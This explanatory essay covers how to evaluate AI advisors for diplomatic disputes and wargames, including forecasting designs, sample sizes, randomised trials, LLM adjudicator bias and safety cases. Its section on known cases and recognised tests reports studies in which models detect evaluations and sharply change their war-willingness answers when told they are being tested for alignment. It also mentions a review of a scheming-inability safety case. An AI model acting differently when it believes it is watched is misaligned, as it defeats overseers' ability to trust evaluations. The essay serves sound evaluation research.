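An evaluator can take a dispute that a model handles well and break one assumption at a time. In the examples below, the advisor works for government A in its land dispute with B and reads a briefing and a file of letters, speeches, budgets and intelligence reports.

| Assumption | What the evaluator changes | What a good advisor does |
|---|---|---|
| The strategist knows the players and their options | The briefing leaves out a provincial governor who controls the only supply road | Finds the governor in the documents and warns that he could block a deal |
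| The strategist knows the payoffs, and they stay the same | The briefing wrongly describes B as terrified of war, but B's speeches and budget suggest it fears a retreat more | Questions the briefing before recommending a threat |
| Everyone sees the same game | A's file describes its troop movements as an exercise, and B's file describes them as preparation for an invasion | Asks how the movements look to B |
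| Opponents choose their best reply | People play B | Predicts what those people will do, even if it isn't their best reply |
| The rules stay fixed | Halfway through, a court gives B's parliament a veto over any deal | Changes its plan to win over the parliament |

The evaluation needs to include an unaltered version of each altered case. Otherwise, an advisor could pass by always warning that the briefing may be wrong. Suppose one advisor gives this warning in 90% of the cases with a wrong briefing and 80% of those with a correct one, while another gives it in 60% and 10%. The first catches more errors. But if half of all briefings are wrong, a busy minister would soon learn to ignore its warnings, because only 53% of them would be right, compared with 86% of the second advisor's.

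The file also has to contain enough clues. If no document hints at the governor's power, an AI advisor could identify him only by a lucky guess. Evaluators can check this by giving the same file to experienced diplomats, which would also give them a human score to compare against.

Having another model play B would save money, but the model might behave more rationally than real leaders do. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame about defending the Arctic in which an AI adversary behaved in a highly rationalised way that could understate the role of leaders' psychology and political volatility. An advisor that wrongly expects everyone to choose a best reply might do well against such an opponent.

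### Forecasting real conflicts

The cheapest of the three main designs tests whether an advisor can predict how unresolved conflicts will end:

1. Choose the conflicts by a rule fixed in advance, such as every strike notice that a country's large employers receive in March.
2. For each conflict, write a briefing, a list of possible decisions and a deadline.
3. Ask the advisor for the probability of each decision. Get forecasts from people too, and from a simple rule based on how often past strike notices led to strikes.
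4. Lock the forecasts, wait for the events, and score them.

The rule in step 1 stops researchers from picking conflicts with surprising outcomes, which may be a weakness of Green's test. The simple rule in step 3 shows how hard the questions are. If 80% of disputes end in a settlement, an advisor can be right 80% of the time by always predicting one.

Even good forecasts can look bad by chance. A common score, where lower is better, squares the gap between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a strike is 70% likely. An advisor that puts the chance at 70% will score 0.09 or 0.49, for an average of 0.21. An overconfident one that puts it at 100% will score 0 or 1, for an average of 0.30. On a single strike, the overconfident advisor will get the better score 70% of the time. Over 20 such strikes, it will have the better average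 only about 4% of the time.

Instead of waiting for new conflicts, researchers can test models on disguised old ones. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026), which compared how models behave in English and Turkish, masked real conflicts so that the models could not retrieve summaries of them. But a model may still recognise a conflict if too many details remain. An upstream country that fills a new reservoir while its neighbour threatens to bomb the dam, for example, is recognisable as Syria in 1975. If the researchers also remove the dam and the river, they may remove the reason the dispute ended as it did.

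Forecasts show whether an advisor understands where a conflict is heading, but not how well it compares possible moves. Evaluators can ask for a forecast for each move, but can score only the forecast for the move someone makes. They also can't learn much this way about wars between nuclear powers, because such wars have been very rare.

### How many forecasts are enough?

Suppose unaided people are right 31% of the time, like Green's game theorists, and an advisor raises this to 45%. Evaluators usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of forecasts they need in each group is roughly

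7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. This gives 185, and a slightly more exact formula gives about 190. Detecting a rise to 62%, the score of Green's role-players, takes only about 40 per group. A rise to 36% takes about 1,400.

The formula assumes that the forecasts are independent, and forecasts about the same conflict are not. Twenty people who read the same briefing may all fall for the same misleading detail. If the correlation between their results is ρ, then m forecasts about one conflict are worth about

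m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 forecasts are worth about three. The evaluators would then need about 64 conflicts, with 20 forecasts on each, to match 190 independent forecasts. More forecasters would barely help, because even a million forecasts about one conflict would be worth only 3.3. Asking one model the same question a hundred times is even less useful if it keeps making the same mistake.

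Evaluators can reduce the problem by giving both groups the same conflicts, so that an unusually hard one hurts both equally. But an advisor may help with strikes and do harm in border disputes, and only a varied set of conflicts can reveal that difference.

### Trials with live opponents

A randomised trial can measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with an advisor than without one. Researchers write a dispute and give each side private instructions, including its reservation value. They recruit experienced negotiators, pair them at random, and assign each pair to one of three groups, in which neither side, one side, or both sides have an advisor.

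The researchers then score every deal for each side. If a negotiation fails, each side's score is what it gets by walking away. To calculate the uplift, they take the average score of people who had an advisor when their opponents did not, and subtract the average score of people in the same role when neither side had one. They use the group in which both sides have advisors to test whether the advantage remains.

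A fourth group could receive a one-page checklist instead, because anything that makes people stop and prepare may improve their results. The researchers could also put bad advice into a few negotiations to see whether users catch it. This matters because players in the chip-trading experiment often ignored or changed the advice.

Such a trial has to be fairly large. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the researchers need about 250 negotiations in each group to detect an average improvement of 5 points. Each negotiation counts as one observation, even if it includes 30 offers.

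Trials like this differ from contests in which people play against AI, such as an upcoming tournament for American service members listed in *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026). If the AI won, that would show it plays that game well, but it could still be a poor advisor if people misunderstand its advice or follow it at the wrong moments.

Rautenbach's *Play to prevent* argues for using wargames to study the dangers of nuclear AI, focusing on how AI support affects human choices. The same three groups would work for teams in a crisis game.

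Negotiators in an experiment don't have to defend their deal in parliament or face the same opponent next year. A trial can therefore show that an AI advisor helps people negotiate better terms, but not that those terms will last.

### Wargames that change one thing

Wargames can help to show why a model escalates. Researchers could start with a border crisis and write two versions of three features:

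- The model's goal is to keep its country safe, or to settle the dispute on its own terms.
- The crisis has no deadline, or it ends after ten turns.
- The model picks its moves from a list, or describes them in its own words.

This makes eight combinations. The researchers run each one 75 times, for 600 runs. To measure the effect of the goal, they compare the 300 runs that have one goal with the 300 that have the other. Both groups have the same mix of deadlines and answer formats, so these can't explain the difference. They use the same 600 runs to measure the effects of the deadline and the format. If the researchers instead ran one standard version and three variants 150 times each, every comparison would have only 150 runs on each side.

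With 300 runs on each side of a comparison, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 10% to 18%. The eight combinations can also reveal joint effects, such as a deadline that matters only when the model's goal is to win, but measuring these takes more runs.

Small numbers of runs are especially misleading when the models never use nuclear weapons, as in League and Dawson's games without a set goal. If the true rate of nuclear use were 63%, three runs in a row would still avoid it 5% of the time, so three runs without nuclear use are compatible with any rate up to about 63%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 runs without nuclear use. Lowering it to 1%, which would still be alarming in a model that generals consulted every day, takes 299.

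Researchers can also hold the history of a crisis fixed. Touchent wrote nine rounds of escalation in advance and let the models decide only the tenth. This makes the comparison cleaner, because earlier choices can't explain differences in the tenth round. But this design can't show whether a model would have steered its country into that crisis.

None of this shows how human leaders would behave. Panda and Reddie argue in War on the Rocks that wargames between models provide data about models, not about the human behaviour behind wars. They call it a category error to treat wargaming as a search for best responses, because its purpose is to study how people think. Their objection is fair when such games are used to predict a war, but weaker when they are used to test an advisor, since the evaluator then wants to know how the model behaves.

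### Known cases and recognised tests

A model may do well on a historical case because it has read about it. Disguising the case helps, but a model can sometimes recall the answer without being able to name the case. A better check is to change one fact so that the right answer changes too. An evaluator could rewrite the Greek crisis so that a Greek exit would ruin the creditors and they know it. If a model still predicts that the creditors will hold firm, it may be repeating what actually happened. Unresolved conflicts avoid this problem, as long as nobody reruns the test after the outcome is known.

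A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues studied this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters if it changes the model's answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost could each be high or low, which made 32 scenarios. Every model rated every scenario ten times with the opening sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it.

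The sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. Ratings fell for all 20 models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 26.8 to almost zero. Before the sentence was added, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models, but afterward civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12.

The models mainly gave less weight to success and public support, and their ratings also became less sensitive to military deaths and economic cost. They did not consistently give more weight to civilian deaths, so an evaluator who saw only the lower ratings might wrongly conclude that the models had become more humane.

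Chupilkin did not show that the models were being deceptive, and few real tests are labelled so bluntly. But the version without the sentence also looked a lot like a test, since it consisted of five facts and a request for a number. The models might answer a real official differently from how they answered either version. Evaluators should therefore ask the same question with and without signs of a test, and hide some test cases among a ministry's ordinary work.

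### Who decides whether a plan worked?

In a game with open-ended moves, an adjudicator has to decide what each move achieves. Many AI evaluations use another language model to do this or to grade written advice. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that AI judges can favour longer answers, text like their own, and answers in a particular position on the page.

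An exercise's rules can also reward confident writing. Epstein studied an exercise in which players state the odds that their action will succeed and list points for and against it. A 20-sided die then decides the result. Under the standard rules, a player who claims a 60% chance and lists equal numbers of points for and against will succeed 60% of the time. If the player claims an 80% chance for the same action and lists three more points for it than against, the chance of success rises to 95%. An advisor could therefore win more often just by making its plans sound better.

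To find out how much outcomes depended on the judge, Epstein replayed 378 actions from nine games with the same die rolls, using Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. Rerunning the same judge changed 14% to 16% of outcomes when it set each action's difficulty freely, but 3% to 6% when it started from the rulebook's number and could adjust it. Replacing one judge with the other changed about 3 percentage points more outcomes than the judges' own inconsistency would explain, but nine games are too few to be certain of a difference that small.

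A total score can hide these changes. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successes rose by only eight, from 271 to 279. An evaluator who compared only the totals would think the panel and the rulebook nearly agreed, although they disagreed about more than one action in ten.

A judge can be consistent but wrong if it applies the same bad rule every time. Epstein recommends that evaluators report how often the judge disagrees with itself and how many rulings each conclusion depends on. One of the exercise's published findings depended on only 15 rulings. Human experts should also check a sample of the rulings without knowing which advisor or player made each plan. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), written by a wargaming practitioner, would let AI draft rulings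 but leave the final decision to a person.

Fixed die rolls also reduce the effect of luck. Suppose one plan works 60% of the time and another 50%. If each plan gets its own roll, then in 20% of comparisons the better one will fail while the worse one succeeds. If both plans get the same roll, this can't happen, because any roll high enough for the worse plan is also high enough for the better one.

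### Should AI wargames inform decisions?

Matlin and Riedl (2026), in *Position*, argue that no wargame that relies on language models should inform planning, military doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. They think the proper use of open-ended wargames today is to stress-test the models that influence decisions. They name five ways in which the games can fail, which simple examples can illustrate:

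- Decision laundering: a minister presents a plan as the finding of a wargame, when it really came from the model or from whoever wrote its instructions. Nobody then has to answer for the choice.
- Adjudication opacity: a blockade fails in the game, and nobody can find out why.
- Role collapse: a model that should be playing a cornered dictator starts to reason like a helpful assistant.
- Escalation through adjudication: a player orders a warning shot, and the adjudicator decides that it sank a ship. The crisis gets worse although no player chose to escalate.
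- Failure of strategic imagination: the models keep producing familiar plans and miss something like Red's attack with speedboats and commercial ships in Millennium Challenge.

The tests above would catch some of these failures more easily than others. Replaying the same moves with several adjudicators can reveal one that escalates. Decision laundering is harder to catch because it happens after the game, when people decide how to use the results.

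A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It is auditable if outsiders can check each step. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows why outside checks are useful. Google DeepMind had argued in its safety case that a model could not cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers. The reviewers found that the main claim was broader than the evidence, because it covered an unnamed "AI model X in deployment Y" while the evidence came from specific versions of a model. Several objections also remained unanswered.

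The claim "This model is safe for crisis planning" would have the same weakness. A better claim would specify the model version, its instructions, the kinds of crisis it covers and the staff who use it, and set a limit, such as recommending nuclear use in fewer than 1% of cases. The 299 clean runs would support that claim for simulated crises, but the safety case would still need an argument that real crises would be similar.

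This is a higher standard than armed forces have applied to human wargames, but it is reasonable because a model can produce hundreds of professional-looking games in a day, all with the same hidden error. Matlin and Riedl also point out that wargames can expose failures but aren't safety cases, so passing one doesn't prove that a model is safe.

Margo Cohen is more sceptical in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (2026), published on the political science blog The Duck of Minerva. In a matrix wargame, players argue about what their moves achieve, and Cohen doubts that models will ever be able to run one as a professional does. People bring grudges and favourites to a game, forget things, know less than a model does, and care more about survival than about reaching a set goal. Cohen also doubts that a model would reliably keep a secret.

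A model that remembers every treaty may be a poor stand-in for a tired minister who has forgotten the relevant one. But it goes too far to say that models can never stand in for people, because researchers can give a model a grudge or a limited memory and test whether it then behaves more like a person. Until they have done so, even a thousand games between AI players may only show precisely how models behave, not how people would.

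Those who want more AI wargaming mostly argue that human games are expensive and limited. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* adds that planners tend to start from the worst case, which skews the players' decisions. If a game begins with China already committed to war, it can't show how war might have been avoided. A model could quickly write other opening scenarios. ARI, an American AI policy group, also sees uses for AI in writing scenarios and translating, but warns against adding it to every part of a game. League and Dawson argue that human games have too many variables to control and are run too few times, and that AI players could make proper experiments possible.

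Cohen could accept many of these uses, because a poor opening scenario is easy to discard. The disagreement is about whether a model can replace a human player. Researchers could test this by having people and models play the same game, with and without a deadline. If the deadline changed both groups' decisions similarly, planners could use inexpensive AI runs to choose which versions to repeat with people. The AI runs would be a poor guide to human decisions if the deadline changed only the models' decisions.
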